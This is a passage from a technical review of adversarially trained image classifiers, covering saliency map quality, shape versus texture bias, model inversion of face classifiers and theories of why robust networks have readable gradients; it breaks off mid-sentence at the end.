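By accuracy under attack, the two most robust networks have worse maps than the network trained only on adversarial images. But that accuracy was measured using seven steps of PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 3, which lowered the first AdvProp network's accuracy by only 3.5 percentage points, compared with 20 for the adversarially trained network. A drop this small should be checked with a stronger attack before the AdvProp networks are counted as robust. They may be robust and have mediocre maps, or the attack may have failed on them. Among the other designs, adversarial training raised the localisation score for DenseNet-161 by about six points, barely changed it for MobileNet-v2, and lowered it for AlexNet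 by two.

Nourelahi and colleagues also tried two popular scores that don't need human-drawn boxes. Deletion blanks out the highest-ranked pixels first and records how quickly the predicted probability falls. Insertion starts from a blank image and adds those pixels first. Robust networks scored better than standard networks on deletion and worse on insertion, whatever the saliency method, because they give lower probabilities to begin with. A network's average confidence had a rank correlation of 0.88 with its deletion score, so these scores are a poor way to compare maps across the two kinds of network.

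### Brain scans with a known answer

A bright pixel on the object can still be irrelevant, because some parts of an object don't distinguish it from other classes. McClure, Moraczewski and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Interpretability of fMRI Decoding Using Deep Neural Networks*, tested for this with artificial brain scans. Each scan belongs to one of three classes, A, B or C. Each class has one active region of its own, one that it shares with each of the other two classes, and three that are active in all classes.

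The ideal map for class A is then the pattern of A minus the average of the three patterns. Its value is 2/3 in the region active only for A, 1/3 in regions that A shares with one other class, and 0 in regions common to all three, even though these are just as active in the scan. The value is −1/3 where only B or only C is active, and −2/3 where both are active but A is not. A map's quality is its correlation with this ideal. A second measure compares the map for class B, computed on a scan from class A, with the change that would turn the pattern of A into that of B.

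All the trained models classified the test scans perfectly, but the quality of their maps varied widely. On the first measure, adversarially trained networks generally beat the alternatives, which included SmoothGrad and training with random noise. A simple classifier that compares each scan with the class averages did even better. On the second measure, the adversarially trained network scored best. McClure and colleagues also found that adversarial training improved the maps on real scans from the Human Connectome Project, where they had to estimate the correct map for each person.

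These small networks are very different from ImageNet classifiers. The study is still valuable because its measures account for the gradient's sign and size as well as its location, and an attacker uses the sign.

### Several standards applied to the same networks

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) measured several kinds of saliency map quality on the same networks, using Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and ImageNette (a ten-class subset of ImageNet). Each cell below gives the value for plain gradient maps from the standard network, then from the adversarially trained one.

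| Measure | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy under PGD | 9.5% → 67.7% | 4.8% → 54.3% | 1.6% → 12.2% |
| Sparsity (higher is sparser) | 0.54 → 0.74 | 0.49 → 0.68 | 0.51 → 0.53 |
| Output-side instability (lower is better) | 11.03 → 13.12 | 2.33 → 2.55 | 2.74 → 2.88 |
| Faithfulness (higher is better) | 0.22 → 0.21 | 0.20 → 0.23 | 0.13 → 0.13 |

Sparsity is the Gini index of the map, which is 0 if all pixels are equally bright and close to 1 if a few pixels hold nearly all the brightness. It rose on every dataset, but hardly at all on ImageNette, where training also produced little robustness. Faithfulness, which reflects how far accuracy drops when the highest-ranked pixels are removed, barely changed. This result is much weaker than the one Shah and colleagues obtained with retraining. A sparser map is not necessarily a more accurate account of what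 the network uses.

Adversarial training improved one measure of stability and worsened another. When Bhusal and colleagues added noise to the images, the adversarially trained networks' maps changed less, in line with the earlier ImageNet result. But output-side stability, which divides the change in the map by the change in the network's scores, got worse. Bhusal and colleagues regard this as a defect because the explanation can shift while the output stays almost the same. The worse result may be partly due to the division, since adversarial training is meant to keep the scores steady, and a smaller change in scores raises the ratio. Suppose noise changes a standard network's map by 60% and its scores by 2 units, a ratio of 0.3. If the same noise changes a robust network's map by 20% and its scores by 0.5 units, the ratio is 0.4, which is worse even though the map is steadier.

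As a remedy, Bhusal and colleagues added a step that blurs the network's internal activations during adversarial training. They showed maps from all three kinds of network to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision, who rated from 1 to 5 how far each map gave them enough information to understand the decision. The averages were 2.08 for standard networks, 2.99 for adversarially trained ones and 3.33 for those with blurring. Ordinary adversarial training therefore brought the maps only to the midpoint of the scale, and some students called these maps sharper but incomplete. Adversarial training also raised average trust in the classification from 2.02 to 3.08, even though it lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images from 90.9% to 80.5%.

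When the students saw the three maps side by side, 58% preferred the one from the network with blurring and 27% preferred the one from ordinary adversarial training. Yet the two kinds of network had nearly the same robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, at 53.9% and 54.3% respectively.

### Faces recovered from the gradient

If a robust network's gradient contains recognisable structure, other kinds of attacker may be able to use it. In a model inversion attack, the attacker uses a face classifier's gradients to steer an image generator towards the face of a person in the training data. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) plotted the loss gradients during such attacks, and those of adversarially trained classifiers traced the eyes, nose, mouth and contours of the face.

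Whether adversarially trained classifiers leak more than undefended ones depends on how the reconstructed faces are evaluated. Usually, a separate classifier, the evaluator, is used to identify the person in each image. On the FaceScrub dataset, a standard evaluator recognised 82% of the faces recovered from an undefended classifier, but only 68% and 43% of those from two adversarially trained ones. An adversarially trained evaluator recognised 46%, 93% and 90% of the same images, respectively. Smith and colleagues treat neither evaluator as the truth. The robust evaluator may be better at detecting visible facial structure, or it may simply respond to the same features as the robust classifiers. A third measure, the distance to the real faces according to a face-recognition network, put the undefended classifier between the two robust ones.

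Across a wider set of classifiers, ordinary and adversarial accuracy together predicted leakage fairly well. On classifiers left out of the fit, the pseudo-R² (a measure of fit that is 1 for perfect prediction) was between 0.60 and 0.74, depending on the attack and the judge. Predictions based on how well the gradients aligned with the images the generator can produce reached a pseudo-R² of only 0.085.

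The pictures of the gradients also didn't reliably show whether an attack would work. With a privacy defence called NegLS, the gradients clearly showed a face, but the usual attack succeeded only 10.5% of the time. After Smith and colleagues changed the attack's loss and raised its learning rate, it succeeded 69.2% of the time. Another defence, Trap-MID, had sparse gradients that showed much less of a face, but the adapted attack still raised the success rate from 40.1% to 87.3%.

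## Do robust networks recognise objects by shape?

A saliency map that traces an object's outline shows that small changes along the outline would change the network's output. It doesn't show that the network recognises the object by its shape, though researchers have often concluded this. That depends on how the network responds when an image keeps the object's outline but changes its surface, or the reverse, which the gradient at one unaltered photograph can't show.

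### Outlines in the map of a network that ignores shape

A very small network makes the gap between the two claims plain. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, analysed one that slides a single 3-by-3 filter w over a grey image x, passes each response through a ReLU unit and adds up the results:

l(x) = Σ max(0, (w∗x)_ij)

The term (w∗x)_ij is the filter's response at position (i, j). Nine filter positions cover each pixel, and the pixel's derivative is the sum of the filter weights from the positions where the unit is on. In a flat part of the image, the same units are on around every pixel, so the derivative is constant. At an edge, different units are on, so the derivative changes. The map therefore shows edges even when the filter is random.

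Yet this network cannot recognise a shape, because it adds up local responses without recording where they occurred. Cutting a photograph into large blocks and rearranging them changes the sum only through the responses along the cuts.

Adebayo and colleagues also ran two tests on trained networks. In one, they replaced the learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the saliency maps before and after. In the other, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of those labels, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. A method whose maps hardly change in these tests cannot be showing what the network learned.

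The plain input gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed, as did its combination with Grad-CAM, whose maps stayed the same however many layers were random. Results were mixed for the gradient multiplied by the image and for integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a blank image to the photograph before multiplying. With random top layers in Inception v3, the rank correlation between the old and new signed maps fell almost immediately to zero, but a viewer could still see the photograph's bird in the new maps because they had been multiplied by the image. An ordinary edge detector, which uses no network, produced pictures very similar to some of the maps.

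These results are partly reassuring about robust networks. The usual comparison is between the plain gradients of a robust network and a standard network with the same architecture, on the same photograph. If only the robust network's map is clean, the difference must come from the learned weights. But weights that respond to shape could produce a clean map, and so could weights that respond to any strong contrast or merely vary smoothly.

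### Images in which shape and texture disagree

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) tested convolutional neural networks (CNNs, the kind used in most of this research) on images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. They made these images with style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface of another. Their best-known example is a cat with the skin of an elephant. A standard ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%, followed by indri (a kind of lemur) at 26.4% and black swan at 9.6%. People mostly classify such images by shape, a tendency called shape bias.

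A network's bias towards shape or texture depends on its training images. Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to rely on shape by using Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet whose images are repainted with different textures. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) gives this network's shape bias as 81.4%. After further training on ordinary ImageNet, the network chose texture 79.7% of the time.

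Chen and colleagues then asked whether adversarial training has a similar effect. They compared standard and adversarially trained versions of three networks. The adversarial training used an ℓ2 budget of 3. The cue-conflict test used 1,200 images, each mixing two of 16 everyday categories. For the other tests, they took photographs that both versions of a network classified correctly and removed one kind of information. Each cell gives the result for the standard network, then for the robust one.

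| Test | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape chosen over texture | 26.4% → 65.3% | 25.1% → 65.6% | 22.2% → 70.4% |
| Accuracy, scrambled patches | 34.6% → 16.9% | 49.7% → 31.2% | 58.0% → 34.5% |
| Accuracy, repainted surfaces | 6.3% → 9.1% | 13.7% → 12.5% | 10.7% → 15.6% |
| Accuracy, pure black and white | 20.1% → 35.3% | 43.5% → 44.6% | 17.0% → 53.9% |
| Accuracy, silhouettes | 7.7% → 9.3% | 10.2% → 24.1% | 4.0% → 22.3% |

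On average, the robust networks chose the shape 67% of the time and the standard networks 25%. These shares exclude answers that matched neither the shape nor the texture, which made up 27% to 44% of all answers, depending on the network. Choosing shape when it conflicts with texture also doesn't show how well a network can use shape. The robust networks may choose it only because adversarial training has weakened their response to texture.

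Scrambling a photograph, by cutting it into a grid and shuffling the pieces, destroys the overall shape but keeps much of the texture. It hurt the robust networks far more than the standard ones. The robust networks usually did better on images with little or no texture. Chen and colleagues call this advantage consistent, but the robust GoogLeNet did slightly worse than the standard one on repainted images. Even the best robust network recognised fewer than a quarter of the silhouettes, although any answer within the right one of 16 broad categories counted as correct. Robust networks evidently use shape more than standard ones do, but they can rarely recognise an object from its outline alone.

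### Is it shape, or just coarse structure?

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary images, and lower accuracy alone might change how a network behaves. To control for this, Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested an "underfit" network alongside a standard ResNet-18 and nine adversarially trained ones. The underfit network was trained on ordinary images, but its accuracy was close to that of some of the robust networks.

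They altered the test images by style transfer, by shuffling patches and by saturation. Saturation pushes every pixel value towards 0 or 1, which removes much of the texture and sharpens the edges. At their strongest setting, a value of 0.6 becomes 0.998 and 0.4 becomes 0.002. The table shows results on Caltech-256, a collection of photographs in 257 categories, for images that the network had classified correctly before the change. The robust network in the last column was trained against PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

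| Change to the image | Standard | Underfit | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repainted surfaces | 16.8% | 9.8% | 19.8% |
| Strongest saturation | 20.0% | 23.1% | 51.9% |
| Shuffled, 2 by 2 patches | 84.8% | 75.6% | 58.1% |
| Shuffled, 4 by 4 patches | 51.5% | 33.4% | 20.1% |
| Shuffled, 8 by 8 patches | 10.8% | 6.0% | 7.7% |

The robust network did much better than the underfit one on saturated images and worse on images cut into 2 by 2 or 4 by 4 patches, so lower accuracy doesn't explain the pattern. No network could recognise much in images cut into 8 by 8 patches. The robust network's advantage on repainted images was small here but clear on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, where its accuracy was 18.8%, compared with 7.3% for the standard network and 7.2% for the underfit one.

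Zhang and Zhu also filtered the Caltech-256 images by spatial frequency. A low-pass filter keeps gradual changes in brightness and colour and removes fine detail, and a high-pass filter does the opposite. On low-pass images, the standard network scored 15.8% and the adversarially trained one 71.1%. On high-pass images, they scored 16.5% and 3.6% respectively.

Zhang and Zhu take the filtering result as support for shape, because texture is largely fine detail while contours are more like coarse structure. However, a network that responded to large patches of colour, or to coarse textures such as broad stripes, would also do well on the filtered images without using outlines. The losses from shuffling show that the arrangement of large parts matters too, which patches of colour would explain only if their positions mattered. Together the two tests are evidence that robust networks rely on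 large-scale structure, of which the outline is one part.

### Simpler features inside the network

Chen and colleagues found fewer units that respond to objects and their parts in robust networks than in standard ones. One might expect more such units if robust networks recognised objects by shape as people do. The study used Network Dissection, which labels each channel (the output of one filter across the image) with the human concept whose marked regions it overlaps best. The robust GoogLeNet had 102% more colour detectors and 34% more texture detectors than the standard one, but 20% fewer object detectors and 26% fewer part detectors. In AlexNet, adversarial training removed 30 dog detectors and added 40 sky detectors.

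A network with a strong shape bias can contain more texture detectors than one with a strong texture bias. To see what the channels contributed, Chen and colleagues switched them off one at a time and counted how many cue-conflict answers changed. In the standard AlexNet, texture channels mattered almost twice as much for texture answers as for shape answers. In the robust AlexNet, they mattered about equally for both. So the labels describe a channel's role rather poorly. For example, a channel labelled "spiralled" in the standard AlexNet also helped it recognise clocks and car wheels. Chen and colleagues regard most units in the robust networks as general detectors of simple features, which later layers can combine into shapes.

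Adversarial training also made many filters smoother. Smoother filters have lower total variation, which is the sum of the differences between neighbouring weights. Average total variation fell from 110.2 to 63.6 in AlexNet and from 36.5 to 22.8 in GoogLeNet, but rose slightly in ResNet-50, from 18.4 to 20.0. When Chen and colleagues added noise to the images, the first layer of the robust AlexNet filtered out most of it, while the standard network's first layer let it through.

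Backpropagation computes the pixel derivatives by passing the gradient back through the first layer's filters, so smooth filters tend to produce smooth saliency maps. Chen and colleagues note that their findings are consistent with the smoother gradients of robust networks. The maps could therefore look clean partly because of the first layer, whether or not the later layers use shape.

### Were standard networks biased towards texture at all?

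The case for shape in robust networks rests partly on a contrast with texture-biased standard networks. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute that half of the contrast. They raise three objections to the cue-conflict test:

- The "texture" that style transfer adds also carries colour and pieces of the second object's contours.
- It covers the background as well as the object, so it takes up more of the image than the shape does.
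- In the comparison with people, participants clicked on icons that showed silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

They also argue that a forced choice shows which cue is more conspicuous, which may not be the cue a network relies on in ordinary photographs. They instead weaken one cue at a time and measure the remaining accuracy. They tested twelve networks and twenty people on 800 images from 16 categories, shuffling a 3-by-3 grid of patches to disrupt global shape and a 6-by-6 grid to disrupt local shape (the contours of parts). To reduce texture, they used a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but largely preserves edges. The table gives accuracy as a share of accuracy on the original images.

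| Viewer | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% |

Disrupting local shape reduced the basic ResNet-50's accuracy far more than removing texture did. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape, though they find that modern training reduces this reliance.

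Burgert and colleagues removed more of the shape information than of the texture. By their own measures of edges and fine detail, 6-by-6 shuffling left about 18% of the shape information, while the bilateral filter left about 52% of the texture. A network that keeps 80% of its accuracy after this filtering may well depend on the remaining texture. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that some texture survives their filter and that shuffling adds artificial block edges.

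A stronger way of removing texture gives nearly the opposite result. In *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition*, Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025) spread colour within regions of an image, but not across strong edges, until little texture remained. For the texture version, they divided the image into 32 irregular cells and filled each with a random piece of the photograph. A ResNet-101 correctly classified 33% of the smoothed images and 85% of the cut-up images. The cells were about as large as the patches in a 6-by-6 grid, so patch size does not explain the disagreement, though the networks and their training differed.

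Estimates of how strongly standard networks depend on texture vary with the method used to remove it, so the question is unsettled. The ranking of networks by shape bias is more stable. Across 43 classifiers, Heinert and colleagues' measure, which puts no cues in conflict, still had a rank correlation of 0.905 with the cue-conflict measure.

The comparison between robust and standard networks is therefore better supported than the original claim about texture. Both networks in each of Chen and colleagues' pairs were tested on the same altered images, so an oversized texture cue can't by itself explain why one gave the shape label far more often than the other. The shuffling tests show the same difference without a forced choice. Burgert and colleagues do cast doubt on whether that difference is a switch from texture to shape, since it may instead be a switch from local shape to larger structure.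 But none of their twelve networks was adversarially trained, so their study doesn't settle which description is right.

### Does a preference for shape bring robustness?

If adversarial training increases shape bias, networks with greater shape bias might also be more robust. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, looked for this link in 118 networks. They took scores on 106 benchmarks from Brain-Score, a library that compares networks with brain recordings and human behaviour and tests them on engineering tasks. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack at ℓ∞ budgets of 0.25/255, 0.5/255 and 1/255, which are far below the usual 8/255 and were chosen to separate the networks.

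Average scores for similarity to people or brains predicted robustness only weakly. The average for similarity to brain recordings explained at most 13% of the variation in robust accuracy. The behavioural average explained 7.1%, and only at the smallest budget. At larger budgets, many individual behavioural benchmarks correlated negatively with robustness. The engineering average explained the most variation, up to 27%.

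Some individual benchmarks predicted robustness much better, including three that use cue-conflict images. In their conclusion, Hoak and colleagues describe the best predictors as measures of a preference for texture over shape, but a higher score on these three means the network chose shape more often. Their result therefore agrees with Chen and colleagues'. It doesn't show that shape bias causes robustness, because adversarial training raises both. Any adversarially trained networks in the collection would create a correlation even if shape bias had no effect on robustness.

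Hoak and colleagues also had to leave out seven networks whose first layers imitate the primary visual cortex, because AutoAttack failed to run on them. They attribute the failure to altered or masked gradients and suggest that earlier reports of these networks' robustness may have been too optimistic.

Zhang and Zhu's results contain a more direct counterexample. On Tiny ImageNet, a network they trained against the one-step attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 classified 20.2% of repainted images correctly, slightly more than the 18.8% for the network trained against PGD with a budget of 8/255. On the most strongly saturated images, the first network scored 20.1%, compared with 1.9% for the standard network. Yet its accuracy under PGD with a budget of 8/255 was 0.13%. It may resist smaller perturbations, but its good results in shape tests are not evidence of robustness at the usual budget.

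Nor does robustness make a network's idea of an object match a person's. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the set of all possible images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. To sample the set for "dog", for instance, they started from random noise and followed the gradient of the dog probability until it passed 90%. They repeated this from many starting points and estimated the number of dimensions that the samples occupy:

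d = (Σ λ_j)² / Σ λ_j²

The λ_j are the variances of the samples along their principal directions. If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, d is 10.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. By this measure, natural images of one class occupied about 10 dimensions, while the images that a standard network confidently assigned to one class occupied about 3,060. Across 18 networks, the second number fell as robust accuracy rose, but it was still about 250 for the most robust networks. Salvatore and colleagues call the gap "exponential misalignment", because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. They argue that adversarial examples exist because a set this large passes close to every image.

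The correlation is weaker evidence for that explanation than it may seem. The search stops when confidence passes 90%. A fragile network reaches that level after a tiny change to the noise, so its samples remain almost pure noise, which varies in nearly every dimension. A high d may therefore partly be another measure of the network's fragility. The threshold is also harder for robust networks to reach, since their confidence on correctly classified test images is typically only 60–70%.

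The samples are more relevant to shape. One network had a robust accuracy of 43.2%, but none of the samples it classified confidently contained a recognisable object. People could recognise a horse, a dog and a deer in samples from the most robust network, which had a robust accuracy of 71.1%. These samples came from the classes with the fewest dimensions, between 80 and 140. A network that required a dog's outline would not classify an image without one as a dog with 90% confidence. These results don't contradict the readable maps or the shape tests, because both start from photographs of real objects.

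A network can use cues in a human-like way and still recognise images very differently from people. Of the models Burgert and colleagues tested, CLIP came closest to people in its use of cues. Yet Salvatore and colleagues easily found images that looked like noise but that CLIP matched to "a photo of a bedroom" with a similarity of 0.6, when real photographs typically score about 0.3 for simple captions. These images occupied more than 135,000 of the 150,528 dimensions of the input space. A caption of random letters gave much the same result.

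## Why would robustness make gradients readable?

Adversarial training trains a network only to classify images correctly after an attacker has changed them, so any structure in the saliency map is a side effect. Researchers have linked this side effect to four properties: the gradient may resemble the image, have few large entries, run along the directions in which natural images vary, or point towards the nearest decision boundary. Most of the theory explains why a robust network would have a readable map. Using a readable map as evidence of robustness requires inference in the other direction, so it matters whether each explanation also works in reverse.

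### Gradients that resemble the image

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, started from the linear classifier. They define robustness at an image x as the ℓ2 distance from x to the nearest decision boundary, and compare it with a quantity they call alignment:

α(x) = |⟨x, g⟩| / ‖g‖

Here g is the gradient of the predicted class's score, ⟨x, g⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries of x and g, and ‖g‖ is the gradient's Euclidean length. For a given image, alignment is largest when the gradient is a scaled copy of the image or of its negative.

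If a linear classifier has two classes and no bias term, its score is ⟨x, w⟩ and the sign of the score gives the class. Alignment and robustness are then the same number:

1. An attacker who adds e to the image changes the score by ⟨e, w⟩.
2. Among changes of a given length, the one that points directly along or against w has the largest effect, which is ‖e‖·‖w‖.
3. The score reaches zero once this effect equals |⟨x, w⟩|, so the distance to the boundary is |⟨x, w⟩| / ‖w‖.
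4. The gradient is w at every image, so this distance is α(x).

A four-pixel image x = (1, 1, 0, 0), where 0 is mid-grey and darker pixels have negative values, gets a score of 2 from a classifier with weights (1, 1, 0, 0) and also from one with weights (1, 1, 3, −3). The image is 2/√2 = 1.41 from the first classifier's boundary but only 2/√20 = 0.45 from the second's. To reach the second boundary, the attacker adds (−0.1, −0.1, −0.3, 0.3). The last two pixels account for 1.8 points of the 2-point drop in score, although they contributed nothing to the original score. The first classifier's saliency map is a copy of the image, while the second's is brightest where the image is blank.

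The equality no longer holds with a bias term b, which moves the boundary without changing the gradient. With weights (1, 1, 0, 0) and b = −1.9, the distance to the boundary falls from 1.41 to 0.07, but the map is still a perfect copy of the image. With a bias, robustness is at most α(x) + |b| / ‖w‖. A very robust classifier with a small bias must therefore have a well-aligned gradient, but good alignment does not guarantee robustness.

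Deep ReLU networks behave similarly. Without bias terms, doubling every pixel value doubles every score, and Etmann and colleagues show that the linear result then holds with two changes. The gradient must be taken of the predicted class's lead over a rival class, and the distance can only be estimated, by dividing that lead by the length of its gradient. Real networks have biases, and a saliency map usually shows the gradient of one score instead of a lead. Each of these differences adds an error term to the upper limit on robustness. The theory therefore supports inferring alignment from robustness only when the error terms are small, and it does not guarantee that an aligned network is robust.

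To test the relation, they trained 16 networks for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and seven versions of a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, varying the strength of a penalty on the squared length of the loss gradient. They attacked 1,000 images per network. Median alignment rose with median robustness on both datasets, although on MNIST alignment eventually levelled off.

Across individual images, alignment correlated closely with estimated distance on MNIST, but there was no visible correlation for any of the ImageNet networks. On photographs, alignment therefore doesn't show which of a network's images are hardest to attack. The median of ⟨x, g⟩ / ‖g‖ on ImageNet was close to zero, so the gradient was about as likely to resemble the photograph's negative as the photograph itself. The spread of these values around zero grew with robustness.

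Greater robustness may not be the only reason for the rise in alignment. Across the ImageNet networks, the alignment term (for the gradient of the lead) grew from less than 55% of the upper limit to almost 85%. Etmann and colleagues conjecture that the penalty made these networks more linear, which would strengthen the link between robustness and alignment as well as raise both. On MNIST the opposite happened, with the bias terms suddenly becoming important at a median robustness of about 2.4, roughly where alignment stopped rising.

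Alignment is also an imperfect measure of readability because it depends on how the image is coded. Adding a constant to every pixel value and adjusting the network's biases to compensate leaves the map unchanged but changes the alignment. Whether training a network for better alignment would make it robust is a separate question (see "Does training for readable gradients make a network robust?").

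### An attack budget that works like a penalty

The argument from alignment uses the ℓ2 norm, but researchers train many networks against ℓ∞ attacks. A small ℓ∞ attack of size ε changes the score by about ε times the gradient's ℓ1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Training against these attacks should therefore reduce the ℓ1 norm, and penalizing this norm tends to produce vectors with few large entries.

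The choice of norm affects which weights a penalty favours. For a two-pixel image x = (1, 0.5), the weights (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.4) both give a score of 1. Their ℓ1 norms are 1 and 1.2, so an ℓ1 penalty favours (1, 0), which uses only the brighter pixel. Their ℓ2 norms are 1 and 0.89, so an ℓ2 penalty favours (0.8, 0.4), which is a scaled copy of the image. Training against ℓ2 attacks should therefore encourage gradients that resemble the image, and training against ℓ∞ attacks should encourage sparse ones.

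Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, proved a version of this for two-layer ReLU networks with two classes. Their training objective has three parts: the ordinary loss, a term for how far an attacker can move the score in the harmful direction within the budget ε, and weight decay, a penalty on large weights with strength λ. The theorem lets the number of training images and neurons grow without limit while ε and λ shrink to zero at matching rates. With n images and n neurons, for example, both can be n^(−1/3). Some subsequence of the trained networks then converges to a classifier f with the lowest possible expected loss. Among all classifiers that achieve this loss, f has the smallest value of

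average of ‖∇f‖₁ over the data + α · complexity of f

In this formula, α is the limit of λ/ε (not the alignment), and complexity reflects how large a network's weights must be to compute f. If several classifiers are equally good, adversarial training picks one with a small ℓ1 gradient norm and low complexity.

This setting differs from how people train image classifiers. Practical networks have many layers, and their budgets stay at a value such as 8/255 instead of shrinking to zero. The objective matches ordinary adversarial training only for certain losses, which do not include cross-entropy. The theorem also assumes that every input in a region can occur, and under this assumption cross-entropy has just one best score function, so the tie-breaker has no effect. For networks trained with that loss, any pressure towards sparsity has to come from finite data and a non-zero budget, which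 the theorem does not cover.

The experiments nevertheless agree with the theory. In one, the data were points in a plane. Both labels were equally likely throughout a central square, so the data did not determine where the boundary should run within it. Standard training produced a jagged boundary there. Training against ℓ∞ attacks produced a boundary with stretches parallel to the axes, where only one entry of the gradient is non-zero. Training against ℓ2 attacks produced a roughly diagonal boundary.

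Lunk and colleagues also trained two-layer networks with 4,096 hidden neurons to distinguish frogs from ships in CIFAR-10. They measured the gradients' Hoyer sparsity, which is 0 if all entries are equally large and 1 if only one is non-zero. Sparsity was 0.12 after standard training, with or without weight decay, 0.20 after adversarial training, and 0.22 with the objective from the theorem. Sparsity at this level doesn't make a map readable, since a vector of 3,072 random Gaussian values, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, has a Hoyer sparsity of about 0.21.

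Deeper networks showed the same trend. In ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet, larger ℓ∞ budgets produced sparser gradients, and even budgets too small to reduce accuracy much made the gradients clearly sparser. The gradients were only loosely sparse, since most entries were close to zero but few were exactly zero.

Switching to ℓ2 attacks gave a more demanding test of the theory, which predicts no gain in sparsity in this case. As predicted, the Hoyer sparsity of the CIFAR-10 networks did not rise, and it fell slightly as the attack budget grew. But sparsity is not the whole explanation of readable maps, because networks trained against ℓ2 attacks also have readable gradients, as do the smoothed classifiers that Kaur and colleagues tested.

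A sparse gradient does not imply robustness either. A classifier that reads a single pixel has the sparsest possible gradient, but an attacker can flip its decision with a tiny change to that pixel if the score is close to the boundary. Robustness depends on the gradient's length relative to the top class's lead over the runner-up, and Hoyer sparsity ignores that length.

### Flat in directions that natural images never take

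Natural photographs are a tiny fraction of the images that pixels can form. Many researchers picture them as lying on or near a curved surface, called the data manifold, with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. At any photograph, some directions of change, such as turning a dog's head or brightening the sky, run along this surface. Most directions lead off it and add something like static.

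Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues, in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, proposed that a gradient looks more meaningful the more of it lies along the manifold. To test this, they needed images with a known manifold, so they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses images to a few numbers and rebuilds them, and used it to generate handwritten digits from ten numbers each. Each image has 1,024 pixels but can vary in only ten directions.

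They then divided the length of the part of the gradient along the manifold by the length of the whole gradient. This fraction averaged 0.31 for a standard network and 0.68 for one trained against ℓ2 attacks, compared with about 0.1 for a random vector. Adversarial training also raised the fraction on CIFAR-10 and on two sets of medical images. However, a fraction of 0.68 still leaves about 54% of the gradient's squared length off the manifold.

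In a user study, people compared the two parts of each gradient-based map and chose the part along the manifold as more meaningful in all 580 comparisons. The method almost guarantees this result, because moving in any direction along this manifold changes one digit-like image into another, and even random noise would look digit-like after the same projection. People's preferences between whole maps are more informative. They preferred the map with a larger fraction along the manifold in 315 of 458 comparisons.

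Why would robust training turn the gradient towards the manifold? Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, start from how a network responds to noise. For a small amount of noise u, the score changes by about ⟨g, u⟩. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the average squared change is σ²‖g‖². If one keeps only the part of the noise that leads off the manifold, the average is σ²‖g_off‖², where g_off is the part of the gradient off the manifold. The ratio is

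‖g_off‖² / ‖g‖²

A model is therefore relatively insensitive to very small, random off-manifold noise if and only if its gradient runs mostly along the manifold. This equivalence does not determine the model's absolute sensitivity.

Suppose two networks each have a lead of 1. In network A, the lead's gradient has a component of length 10 along the manifold and a component of length 1 off it. In network B, both components have length 1. Only 1% of A's squared gradient lies off the manifold, compared with half of B's, so A should have the more readable map. But if both networks are roughly linear, A is more fragile, because its decision boundary is only 0.10 away, compared with 0.71 for B.

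Srinivas and colleagues suggest that robust training flattens the network mainly off the manifold. A penalty on the squared gradient splits into a part along the manifold and a part off it. Shrinking the first part tends to raise the classification loss, because the network has to respond to some changes along the manifold to tell the classes apart. The penalty can shrink the second part without reducing accuracy, because all the training images lie on the manifold. The researchers present this explanation as a hypothesis with experimental support, not a proof. It also assumes that the data lie on a thin surface, which the sparsity theorem rules out by assuming that inputs can occur anywhere in a region.

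They also explain why such a gradient might pick out the object and ignore the background. A Bayes optimal classifier is an ideal one that assigns every class its true probability. The gradient of its log-probability for a class is the direction that makes the image more typical of that class, minus a weighted average of the corresponding directions for all classes. A background unrelated to the class contributes equally to both terms and cancels out. With a thousand classes, however, the background usually carries some information about the class, so even the ideal classifier's map should highlight it.

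To test these ideas, Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with a gradient penalty, with randomized smoothing and with ℓ2 adversarial training, each at many strengths. They estimated the manifold with an autoencoder and measured how much the output changed under noise along it and off it. For readability, they compared each gradient with the direction in which a diffusion model, a type of image generator, would change the image to make it more probable. A perceptual similarity score supplied the comparison. All three training methods led through the same three regimes as their strength increased:

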